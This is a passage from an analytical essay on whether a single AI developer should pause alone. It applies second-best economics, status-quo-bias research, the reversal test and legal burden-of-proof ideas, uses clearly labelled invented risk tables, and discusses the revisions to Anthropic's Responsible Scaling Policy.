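E[s | x] = (u·d + v·x) / (u + v).

If the study is very precise, u is close to zero and the answer is close to x whatever the decision-maker's starting point, but if the study is poor, the answer stays close to d. Lipsey describes his disagreement with Ng in similar terms, saying that the less information there is, the closer Ng's advice comes to the first-best rule and the closer his own comes to the status quo.

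### What happens if the curve is not concave

Both defaults depend on the assumption about the curve's shape. Lipsey points out that a curve for the welfare of a whole society cannot be concave everywhere, because then a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the society's welfare to zero. People would instead stop buying peanuts, and raising the tax further would have no effect. The curve must therefore flatten far from its peak. Beyond the point where it starts to flatten, a step in a random direction raises welfare more if it goes toward the peak than it lowers welfare if it goes away, so moving is better on average than staying put.

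In Lipsey's example with the 10% tax, this point comes at a tax above 100%. He admits that such a high rate is of little practical interest, but he thinks the point could come sooner in an economy with many goods and many distortions. Lipsey says that if an official doesn't know which part of the curve the current setting is on, even the sign of the expected effect is unknown. In that case, neither the first-best rule nor the status quo follows from the theory.

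Lipsey reports that the economist W. C. Woo defended Ng against this objection in 2010, arguing that the first-best rule still holds for departures that are not drastic, and that a concave curve is a fair average case when precise information is lacking. Woo's later paper, *The Way We Teach Public Economics*, uses Ng's theory to justify textbooks that teach first-best policy. It limits the defence to cases where the unaccounted-for distortion is not large or where policymakers are conservative about intervention.

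Woo uses "conservative attitude" to mean a maximin rule, under which the decision-maker picks the policy with the least bad worst case. In the quadratic example, that policy is the midpoint of the range in which s might lie. Maximin therefore selects the first-best rule if the range is centred on it, or the current setting if the range is centred there. Maximin does not need probabilities, but someone must still say where the range is centred.

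### The three views applied to a lone pause

None of these economists was writing about AI, and they have not endorsed applying their views to a lone pause. In this application, t is one developer's pace and s is the pace that would minimize total risk, given how its rivals behave.

Under Ng's rule, the developer should move at the pace that would be right if every developer complied, which may be slow progress rather than a full stop. Anthropic, for example, has a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. If 75 days is right for everyone, Anthropic would wait 75 days alone under Ng's rule and keep waiting 14 under Lipsey's. By the quadratic formula, 75 days is better than 14 if Anthropic expects the best lone wait to be longer than 44.5 days. If a study put the best lone wait at 40 days, with the same uncertainty as the company's earlier beliefs, Anthropic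 would choose 57.5 days if it had started from Ng's default and 27 if it had started from Lipsey's.

Ng's rule is harder to apply to AI than to taxes. Economists can work out what the tax on a polluter should be in an ideal economy, but no theory gives the ideal pace of AI development. On Amodei's figures the rule gives a lone pause of 75 days, but campaigners who want everyone to stop for years would derive a long one from the same rule. The rule also applies only if, as far as anyone knows, rivals' misconduct is as likely to call for a slower pace than the ideal as for a faster one. A strong imitation effect would favour going slower and a strong replacement effect would favour going faster, so someone who has reason to think one effect is larger is no longer in informational poverty.

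Lipsey's rule favours the developer's present course, but it is not obvious whether that means continuing or pausing. A tax stays the same when an official leaves it alone, whereas a developer that keeps its current pace produces more capable systems every month. The developer would have to continue to keep the speed of research constant, but pause to keep the capability of the most advanced systems constant. In his argument, Lipsey does not specify which of the two the developer should hold constant.

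If the present course means the present speed, Lipsey's rule also requires the safest speed to be, on average, the current one. The board would have to consider speeding up as promising as slowing down. But competition for customers and talent largely determines a developer's current speed, so there is little reason to expect it to be close to the safest one. A separate objection is that people may be attached to the course they are on.

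On the third view, the theory gives no default, and the board has to judge from what it knows about its own situation. Lipsey quotes another economist, Robin Boadway, as saying that the second-best principle "puts the onus on the analyst to judge" whether to choose a uniform tax. Lipsey does accept some presumptions, though. In 2007 he wrote that departures from a competitive market are undesirable on their face unless well-reasoned arguments justify them, based on how markets have performed compared with the known alternatives. AI developers have no comparable record of lone pauses, so a presumption about them would need other support, such as legal or moral reasons for putting the burden on one side.

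### Whether the curve can be concave when catastrophe is possible

If W is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, it must lie between 0 and 1, so the quadratic curve can be right only near its peak. Once a catastrophe is almost certain, a worse choice can add very little to the risk, so the curve must flatten out, for much the same reason as in the peanut example.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−x²/8), where x is the distance between A's pace and the best pace. This bell-shaped curve is concave within a distance of 2 and begins to flatten beyond it. A's board knows x but not whether A is moving too fast or too slowly, and is considering changing A's pace by one unit.

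| Invented figures: chance of avoiding catastrophe | A is 1 unit from the best pace | A is 4 units from the best pace |
|---|---|---|
| A stays where it is | 88% | 14% |
| A steps the right way | 100% | 32% |
| A steps the wrong way | 61% | 4% |
| Average for a blind step | 80% | 18% |

In the first column, A should stay where it is, as Lipsey's argument implies. In the second, a blind step is better than staying. People who think the present course will almost certainly end in disaster therefore have a reason to reject Lipsey's default, even if they don't know which change would help. But the same calculation supports speeding up exactly as much as slowing down, so on its own it is not an argument for a pause.

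A race that one developer wins outright creates a different problem, because a slightly longer pause can make the outcome much worse. A short pause gives the leader time for safety work, but a pause longer than its lead lets a rival win. Suppose the leader, A, would build a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe, each month of pause lowers that risk by one percentage point, and a less careful rival's system would carry a 30% risk. A's lead is equally likely to be four months or eight, and A stays ahead if its pause is no longer than its lead.

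| Invented figures: length of A's pause | Risk if the lead is 4 months | Risk if the lead is 8 months | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 months | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 6 months | 30% | 14% | 22% |
| 8 months | 30% | 12% | 21% |

The pause that would be best with full information, s, is equally likely to be four months or eight, so its expected value is six. The quadratic rule, t = E[s], would therefore choose six months, which is the worst option in the table. Four months is the best, because pausing too long is far worse than pausing too briefly. The rule works only if the curve is concave and errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad.

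Some models and policy proposals contain a cliff of this kind. In Gan's model of two countries, the cliff comes after about 12 months, which is the assumed catch-up time. This holds whether racing at full speed would reach the final level of capability in 18 months or 36, but the best time to start a safety pause shifts from immediately to about 15 months in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also makes the size of the lead decisive. It suggests that the United States could halt at home first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt, but that China would have to be part of the pause from the start if the lead were small or non-existent.

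How abruptly the risk changes when a developer loses the lead depends on whether one winner takes everything. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), that may not happen if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology makes it impossible to monopolise. Losing the lead would then change the risk gradually. A small pause by one of several closely matched developers might have a similarly gradual effect, in which case the arguments of Ng and Lipsey have some force, but a pause long enough to change who leads might change the risk abruptly.

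Woo's condition that the unaccounted-for distortion be small is also hard to meet. When a developer pauses alone, all its rivals may be far from the safe pace, and the board does not know how they will react.

Lipsey gives another reason for staying put, which does not depend on the curve. He says that when officials have no idea which way to move, they should leave a market alone and spend their limited time and money on markets they understand better. This makes sense for a government that oversees millions of markets and can ignore one without spending anything. But A's board has a single decision to make, and continuing to train more capable systems uses far more money and computing power than a pause would.

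## Testing the default for status-quo bias

A's board might favour carrying on simply because A is already doing so. Psychologists and economists call this tendency *status-quo bias*, and it could sway the board's choice of default before anyone has presented evidence about rivals.

### Experiments on status-quo bias and omission bias

The best-known evidence comes from a questionnaire. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked 486 students to make imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read a neutral version in which they had inherited money. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments on offer, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of a question, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared the groups.

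Most options were more popular when they were the status quo. In a question about dividing a budget between car safety and highway safety, 18% of students chose a 70–30 split when the question named no current split. The figure was 52% when 70–30 was the current split and 16% when a different split was current. Samuelson and Zeckhauser sum up all the answers in a formula. If a share N of people would choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N when something else is. Two equally popular options would therefore split 59% to 41% in favour of the current one.

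Another question is closer to choosing a pace for AI development, because students had to pick an amount. Acting as water commissioner in a drought, they divided water between a town and its farmers after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town. The facts about demand were the same in each version, but the previous allocation influenced their choices without fully determining them. Students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

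The students earned nothing for their answers, but people also stick with what they have when the choice affects them. Among Harvard employees aged 42 to 51, the university's traditional health plan covered 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 and 23% of those who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Some of the earlier enrollees may just have wanted to keep their doctors. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred what the other group had.

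Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, investments and job offers, but little or none in the one about car colour. The effect was strongest for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing any given split of the budget were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current split as when another was. They also calculated that the original experiments were too small to measure the effect reliably, and advised caution about calling the bias pervasive.

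They suggest that changing a car's colour costs nothing and people know which colours they like, but that participants may have imagined hidden costs in changing a budget or a job. If so, some of the apparent bias came from reasonable guesses about costs the question didn't mention. A lone pause would be expensive and its results uncertain, so A's board could be prone to the bias and also have good reasons to hesitate.

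*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pools 21 samples from 13 articles and finds an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect is stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There is some sign of publication bias, which would inflate the average.

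Omission bias could push the board towards a pause. In the invented figures with strong replacement, a pause cuts the risk from A's own work from 2 points to 1 but raises the risk from its rivals from 8 points to 9.2. A director who is more troubled by a disaster that A causes than by one it allows could prefer the pause, even though it raises total risk. Some people draw that distinction deliberately, on moral grounds, but it does not support the claim that a pause helps, which is about total risk. Omission bias could also favour continuing. If the directors see training as A's normal business and a pause as a dramatic step, harm from continuing will feel to them like an omission.

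### Three meanings of the status quo

To check its own thinking for status-quo bias, the board first has to know what the status quo is. Bostrom and Ord point out that the term can mean the current value of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. For AI the two differ, because capability keeps rising unless developers stop raising it. People also use the term for the current rules.

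| What stays the same | Who is proposing a change |
|---|---|
| The rate of progress | Anyone who wants A to slow down or speed up |
| The level of capability | Anyone who wants to train a more capable system |
| The rules | Anyone who wants a new law, or a company that wants to drop a promise |

If the status quo is the rate of progress, A's board needs a reason to pause. But a constant rate is hard to define. If A's AI systems take over more of its research, the same budget will produce faster progress, and A would have to cut back to keep its old speed.

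If the status quo is the current level of capability, A needs a reason for every training run that would produce a more capable model. This partly supports campaigners for a pause, but A's pause holds only A's own capability constant. The world's most capable systems keep improving as long as a rival is building them, so a lone pause does not preserve the world's present level.

If the status quo means the present rules, the board has no default, at least where no law requires or forbids a pause. A can stop or continue without changing any rule, and only people who want legislation have to make a case. The answer is different if the rules include a company's own promises. Anthropic was then proposing a change when it weakened its original commitment to pause.

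### The reversal test applied to pace

Bostrom and Ord designed their *reversal test* for a debate about human enhancement. Many people think that raising human intelligence by genetic engineering would do more harm than good, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether lowering intelligence would do more good than harm. Most would say no, which means they think the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. That could be true, but it would be true of few possible levels, so the critics have to explain why it is true of the present one. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

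Suppose one of A's directors says that total risk would rise if A slowed down. To apply the reversal test, we ask whether total risk would fall if A sped up. If the director says yes, the position is consistent, but it supports going faster rather than keeping A's present pace. If the director says no, the position implies that no slightly slower or faster pace would be safer, and the director should explain why.

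If total risk R varies smoothly with A's pace *a*, slowing down by a small amount ε changes risk by about −ε·dR/da, and speeding up by the same amount changes it by about +ε·dR/da. Unless dR/da is zero, one of these lowers the risk. Slowing down and speeding up can both raise it only if today's pace is already at a low point of the curve, or if the curve has a sharp corner there.

The effect of changing A's speed could shift abruptly at its current speed if rivals respond differently to a slowdown than to a speedup. They might fill the gap when A slows down but work harder to keep up when A speeds up.

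| Invented figures, in percentage points | A's own risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pace | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| A slows down and rivals fill the gap | 1.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| A speeds up and rivals lose ground | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| A speeds up and rivals keep up | 3.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

A director who believes the second and fourth rows can oppose both changes without being biased. But if rivals would react this way whatever pace A started from, the argument would justify keeping any pace, so it isn't evidence that the present one is good. The argument also depends on two predictions about rivals, and the one about speeding up needs evidence as much as the one about slowing down.

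One can also defend a current value by identifying a process that would have brought it close to the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept this defence for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because evolution would have selected against a worse ratio. They reject it for intelligence, partly because evolution favours what spreads genes rather than what makes lives go well. Similarly, the defence is weak for A's pace because competition largely sets that pace and does not select for safety.

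The reversal test is less decisive for large changes. Bostrom and Ord concede that a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Someone could reasonably think that stopping for a year and doubling the pace would both raise risk, because the safest pace lies in between. That person still has to say what the safest pace is, because it might be 10% slower than today's, in which case a long pause would backfire and a modest slowdown would help.

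### The double reversal test and a chip shortage

Critics of enhancement can reply that any change has drawbacks, even if the present level of intelligence is not the best. Bostrom and Ord answer with a thought experiment. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Using it seems clearly right. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost nobody would want to add new poison to prevent that. This implies that the increase is good, and the therapy would have produced the same increase if there had never been any poison.

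The general version, the *double reversal test*, applies when someone thinks that raising and lowering a quantity would both be bad. Suppose an outside event threatens to change that quantity. If it would be right to offset the event, and wrong to undo the offset once the event is over, there is a strong case for making the same intervention even without the event.

Suppose a fire at a supplier leaves A short of chips and slows its research as much as the proposed pause would have. Its rivals buy their chips elsewhere. Would safety be a reason to restore A's old pace, for example by developing a training method that needs fewer chips?

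Anyone who expects a pause to backfire should be inclined to see a safety reason to make up for the shortage. The shortage gives rivals the same chance to catch up, but without the good example that a voluntary pause might set. If the 0.3-point imitation effect in the earlier figures came entirely from A's example, the shortage would raise total risk to 10.5%, and the pause to 10.2%. A director who warned that a pause would endanger the world, but sees no safety reason to make up for the shortage, may have objected to the pause mainly because it was a change.

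There is one good reason to oppose both the pause and the recovery. Rivals may keep the ground they have gained even after A recovers, so restoring A's pace would add back A's own point of risk without reducing theirs, for a total of 11.5%. This reason holds only if the replacement effect cannot be reversed, which is a further claim about rivals that the director might never have stated without the example of the shortage.

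When the supplier reopens, a director who would restore the old pace must decide whether A should keep the new method, which with normal supplies makes A faster than it was before the fire. If safety is no reason to give up the method, it would have been worth adopting without a fire, and the director really thinks A should speed up. If A should give it up, the director has consistently treated the old pace as the best but has not yet explained why.

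The same test can support a slowdown. Suppose only A gets a batch of cheap chips, and it offsets the extra speed by waiting 60 days before using each new model in research. When the chips run out, the wait makes A slower than it is today. If A's board would still keep the wait, and rivals are in no better position than they are now, the board has a reason to adopt it immediately.

### Good and bad reasons for keeping the present pace

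Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines status-quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this is sometimes rational. Nebel lists several reasons that can meet the reversal test, including the burden of switching, uncertainty about the alternative and the effort of deciding again. Lipsey's argument for keeping the status quo relies on uncertainty.

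Transition costs can justify keeping something that is not ideal. Bostrom and Ord's example is the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system. A lone pause would leave data centres idle and might drive away staff, but most of these costs fall on A. They support a backfire claim only if they raise total risk, as they would if a good safety team broke up and did not re-form elsewhere. Bostrom and Ord also observe that a permanent improvement has a one-off transition cost but brings benefits indefinitely. A temporary pause cannot do that, and the developer bears transition costs twice, when it stops and when it restarts. Transition costs are therefore a better objection to a pause of a few weeks than to a lasting reduction in pace.

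People may also have made plans that rely on A's present course. Nebel considers a country that drives on the left only because it always has. Switching sides would be dangerous because drivers, cars and road signs all depend on the old rule. But if a genie could change everyone's habits and every sign overnight, past practice would hardly seem a reason to keep driving on the left. Likewise, reliance on A's plans matters because a sudden change would do harm, which A could reduce by giving notice. Most customers rely on existing models, which A can keep selling while it stops training new ones.

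Nebel's main defence of the status quo comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable existing things even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, for example, Job loses his children and later has ten more, but the new children do not make up for the ones who died. Nebel argues that this conservatism lets some preferences for the status quo pass the reversal test, though other reasons can outweigh it.

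Conservatism gives little reason to keep A's present pace, because people do not cherish a rate of progress as they cherish a family or an old university. The valuable things most at stake are the people and institutions that a catastrophe would destroy. Conservatism favours whichever course better protects them, and the two sides disagree about which course that is. Conservatism could also count against AI that transformed existing ways of life without a catastrophe. That would be a reason to hold capability where it is, but a lone pause does not achieve this if rivals continue.

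Other philosophers have questioned the test. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof it imposes. Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that our attachment to the status quo probably has some enduring adaptive value. This is more plausible when the status quo is a custom that has survived for centuries than when it is the current pace of AI development.

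### What pause advocates have to explain

Campaigners who want A to slow down have to answer the same questions. If they say that a 75-day wait is better than a 14-day one, they should be able to say whether 150 days would be better still, and if not, why not. They could answer that A's lead is about three months, so a longer wait would hand the lead to a more dangerous rival. But they would then be conceding that the replacement effect becomes decisive at some point, and they would need evidence about how long A's lead is.

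No pace is slower than a complete stop, but those who want one can still ask for a lower level of capability. If more capable systems would make the world less safe, would it be safer if A also withdrew its newest models and went back to those of two years ago? Bostrom and Ord raise a similar question about a report on medical technology by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried about the effects of much longer lives but said that it would not want to shorten present lifespans, and it did not explain why their current length should be about right.

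Pause advocates have a better answer. People have used A's existing models for some time without a catastrophe, whereas nobody has experience with the next ones. This shows that the present level is better understood than a higher one, though not that it is the best. Supporters of the present pace cannot use this argument as easily, because although the world has survived that pace so far, keeping to it means building systems that nobody has tried.

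The reversal test can show that someone has taken a baseline for granted, but not whether their position is right. Someone who wants A to double its pace passes without offering any evidence that this would make the world safer. Someone who defends A's present pace could fail and still be right, since that pace could be the safest by luck. If the directors find that the cases for continuing and for pausing both take a baseline for granted, they will need some other reason to choose between the two baselines.

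## Deciding who must prove what, and to what standard

Courts often have to decide cases on inconclusive evidence, and lawyers have developed several reasons for making one side lose when doubt remains. A's board could use the same reasons, most of which do not depend on choosing a baseline.

Only some arguments about a pause need a rule of this kind. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), distinguish discussions that have to end in a decision from those that only change how strongly people believe something. A court needs a threshold because it has to find for one party. Two bloggers arguing about whether a pause would backfire don't need one, since each can just become more or less confident. The board, like a court, has to decide, because A will go on training unless the board stops it.

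The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014), recommends settling who bears the burden of proof when a discussion opens, so that the parties cannot keep passing it back and forth. Public arguments about lone pauses often have this problem. One side says nobody has shown that a pause would help, the other says nobody has shown that it would backfire, and both may be right.

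### Grounds for placing the burden on one side

The most familiar rule is that whoever makes a claim must support it. Those who say a lone pause would help must support that claim, and so must those who say it would backfire. A director who says only that the answer is unknown has to support neither. If both sides fail, the board still doesn't know what to do.

Courts usually place the burden of proof on whoever asks them to change something. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a disabled boy challenged a school district's plan for his education, and the US Supreme Court held that they had to prove their case because they were seeking relief. Richard Whately argued more generally in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) that existing institutions have a presumption in their favour, so people who want to alter them must give a sufficient reason. By this reasoning, the burden of proof for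 a lone pause depends on what counts as the status quo.

We also expect people who expose others to danger to justify it. A company that wants to store explosives beside a school has to show that doing so is safe. Most people A's systems could harm never agreed to the risk, so A should have to justify its work. But a pause that backfires also exposes people to danger they didn't agree to, from the work of B and C. So this argument favours a pause mainly for those who think A is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it allows.

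Sometimes one side has most of the evidence. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the school knew far more than they did. The Court replied that the law already gave parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation, and it left the burden of persuasion on them. AI has a similar imbalance. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition of campaign groups said that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

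Outsiders with access to a company's unpublished evidence can reach a different view from the company's. The independent evaluator METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. But A's rivals, B and C, have the best evidence about how they would respond to a pause, and neither A nor its critics can make them share it.

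The remaining basis for assigning the burden and standard of proof is how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

| Ground | Where it puts the burden for a lone pause |
|---|---|
| Making a claim | On both sides, each for its own claim |
| Seeking change | On pause advocates or on A, depending on the baseline |
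| Exposing others to danger | On A for its own systems, though a pause that backfires also exposes others |
| Having the evidence | On A for its lead and its own risks, on neither side for rivals' plans |
| Cost of a mistake | On whichever side wants the course that would do more harm if it were wrong |

These grounds can conflict in a single case. Suppose a director wants A to keep its present speed because B is reckless. The burden of proof falls on the director if it belongs to whoever exposes others to danger, but on the critics if it belongs to whoever wants a change of speed. The director could supply evidence about A's lead, but neither side has good evidence about B. The law doesn't rank these grounds in a fixed order, and judges weigh them differently in different kinds of case.

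### Three positions in the debate about AI

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose observes that governments do not pause most new technologies, and concludes that they should pause AI only if the benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh the costs. Belrose expects the costs to outweigh the benefits because alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, AI could later advance more suddenly, and capability research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

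Belrose is writing about a moratorium imposed by governments, and part of the argument depends on that. A state that forbids something should have to justify it, but a company that stops its own training coerces nobody. The comparison with other technologies also works only if AI resembles them in how much harm it could do, which is disputed. The predicted harms apply to a lone pause better than these two points do, since they resemble the loss of safety research and the replacement effect.

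The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing it that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The best argument for this is that a government can lift an unnecessary ban, whereas nobody may be able to regain control of systems more capable than people.

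But the signatories want everyone to stop, so their statement does not settle whether A should stop alone. Even proof that A's next system is dangerous would not settle it, because a rival could build a more dangerous one.

Others would put no special burden of proof on either side and would compare the expected outcomes of pausing and continuing. Their best argument is that a board which favours one side in advance can end up choosing the course it believes to be more dangerous. But the comparison needs probabilities, and the people best placed to estimate them often work for A. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has followed a fixed rule, such as stopping unless an independent body accepts its safety case. Whoever writes such a rule still has to judge which mistakes are worse, though, and may never state that judgement.

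### A standard based on the cost of each mistake

The board can set the standard of proof by comparing how much risk each mistake would add. In the earlier example where one system is decisive, with A as the careful developer, total risk is 0.140 if A continues. If A pauses, the risk is 0.144 when rivals do not change and 0.132 when they become more careful. A mistaken pause therefore adds 0.004 to total risk, and a mistaken decision to continue adds 0.008.

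Let p be the probability that the pause would backfire, L_P the cost of wrongly pausing and L_C the cost of wrongly continuing. The expected cost of pausing is p · L_P, and the expected cost of continuing is (1 − p) · L_C. Continuing is better when

p · L_P > (1 − p) · L_C,

which means

p > L_C / (L_P + L_C) = 0.008 / 0.012 = 2/3.

A should continue only if a pause is more than two-thirds likely to backfire. At even odds it should pause, because the average risk is 0.138 if it pauses and 0.140 if it continues.

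How likely backfire must be to justify continuing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the example of a one-year pause, where total risk goes from 10.0% to either 10.2% or 8.8%, a mistaken pause adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and a mistaken decision to continue misses a reduction of 1.2 points. Continuing is then justified only if the chance of backfire is above about 86%. If a mistaken pause instead did twice as much harm as a mistaken decision to continue (0.016 against 0.008), any chance above one in three would justify continuing.

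The board may also care about things other than catastrophe. Suppose it considers the delay a pause would cause to medical research as bad as 0.002 of extra risk. A mistaken pause and a mistaken decision to continue would then each be as bad as 0.006 of extra risk, which lowers the threshold to one half. The board would need less evidence that the pause would backfire before rejecting it, even though the chance of backfiring hasn't changed.

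The same formula applies to criminal trials. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

A standard derived in this way always selects the course with the lower expected risk, so it is consistent with the view that neither side should have a special burden. Any other standard can lead the board to choose the course with the higher expected risk. Suppose the board follows a rule in Belrose's spirit and will pause only if the help claim is at least 80% likely. If it thinks the claim is 60% likely, it continues, and expected risk is 0.0032 higher than with a pause. Suppose instead that the board will continue only if backfire is at least 95% likely. If it thinks backfire is 80% likely,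 it pauses, and expected risk is 0.0016 higher than if A had continued.

To be at least two-thirds confident that a lone pause would backfire, the board must think it at least twice as likely to backfire as to help. How much evidence the board needs to reach that level of confidence depends on what it believed beforehand.

| Board's initial probability of backfire | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the pause would backfire than if it would help |
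|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 0.5 |

In the last row, the board can continue without any new evidence, while pause advocates would have to change its mind with evidence at least twice as likely if a lone pause helps as if it backfires. So two directors who accept the same standard may still disagree about which side has more to prove.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a standard of proof should also depend on how it affects people's behavior before they get to court. Making it easier to hold people liable deters more harmful acts, but also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them. The board should therefore consider how its rule for a lone pause would affect people's behavior. If A must stop whenever its tests show a certain danger, its staff have a reason to avoid finding that danger. If A must slow down only when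 its rivals are careful, rivals who want it to slow down have a reason to show that they are careful.

### Producing evidence and persuading the board

The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can fall on different sides. In England and most American states, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

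A's board could divide the burdens in a similar way. To continue development under the two-thirds threshold, A's managers have to persuade the board that a pause would backfire. But they shouldn't have to rebut every way a pause might help. If they showed that A's lead is three months and that the company in second place has weaker safeguards, pause advocates would have to produce some evidence of an imitation effect, for example that B adopted A's last safety measure. Once they had, the managers would have to persuade the board that the effect was too small to make the pause worthwhile.

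A board could also divide the burdens the other way. If it considered a mistaken pause the worse error, it could put the burden of persuasion on pause advocates but still require the managers to produce A's test results, an estimate of its lead and a plan for the computing power that a pause would free. Without that requirement, A could win by withholding evidence. Courts sometimes address this by letting a jury infer that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt its case.

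Failing to find evidence is different from withholding it. Hahn and Oaksford point out that an argument from ignorance can be good or bad, depending on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose the board thinks backfire is 50% likely and orders an inquiry. A thorough inquiry would find signs of backfire 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If it finds none, the probability of backfire falls to 18%. A weak inquiry might find signs only 20% of the time if the claim were true, and still 10% of the time if it were false. Finding none would then lower the probability only to 47%. These figures are invented, but an inquiry that relied on press reports about B and C would probably be closer to the weak one.

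### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic used to place the burden of proof on itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred it from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. From October 2024, it also had to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from its danger thresholds, instead of relying on tests it had fixed in advance. If the company could not meet its own standard, it was to stop by default.

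Meeting that standard became harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause.

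Anthropic's old promise always included an exception for reckless rivals. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the commitment was stricter than this.

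GovAI's analysts describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It once needed evidence that rivals were careless before it could relax, but now it must delay only if there is evidence that rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody knows how careful rivals are, the company can now continue, whereas the old rule favoured restraint.

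Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains the latest wording.

| What the evidence must show | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed to get one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
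| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

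A duty to delay arises only in the first two rows, and a pause is unlikely to backfire in either situation. In the earlier formula, the replacement effect is (q − q′)(b − a), the developer's lost chance of building the decisive system multiplied by the extra danger of its rivals' systems. This product is small if no rival is close, because a short delay then hardly changes q, and also if every close rival is careful, because b is then hardly larger than a.

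Many situations fall between these two. Rivals may be close and somewhat less careful, or nobody may know how careful they are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will then have to use its best judgement. In that case it has no duty to delay, and it doesn't have to show that a delay would backfire. Suppose A followed the same policy and thought a pause was 40% likely to backfire. Under the two-thirds standard it should pause, but under the policy it could continue if it lacked clear or strong evidence about its rivals.

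The two duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The July update clarified that steady progress does not meet this second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

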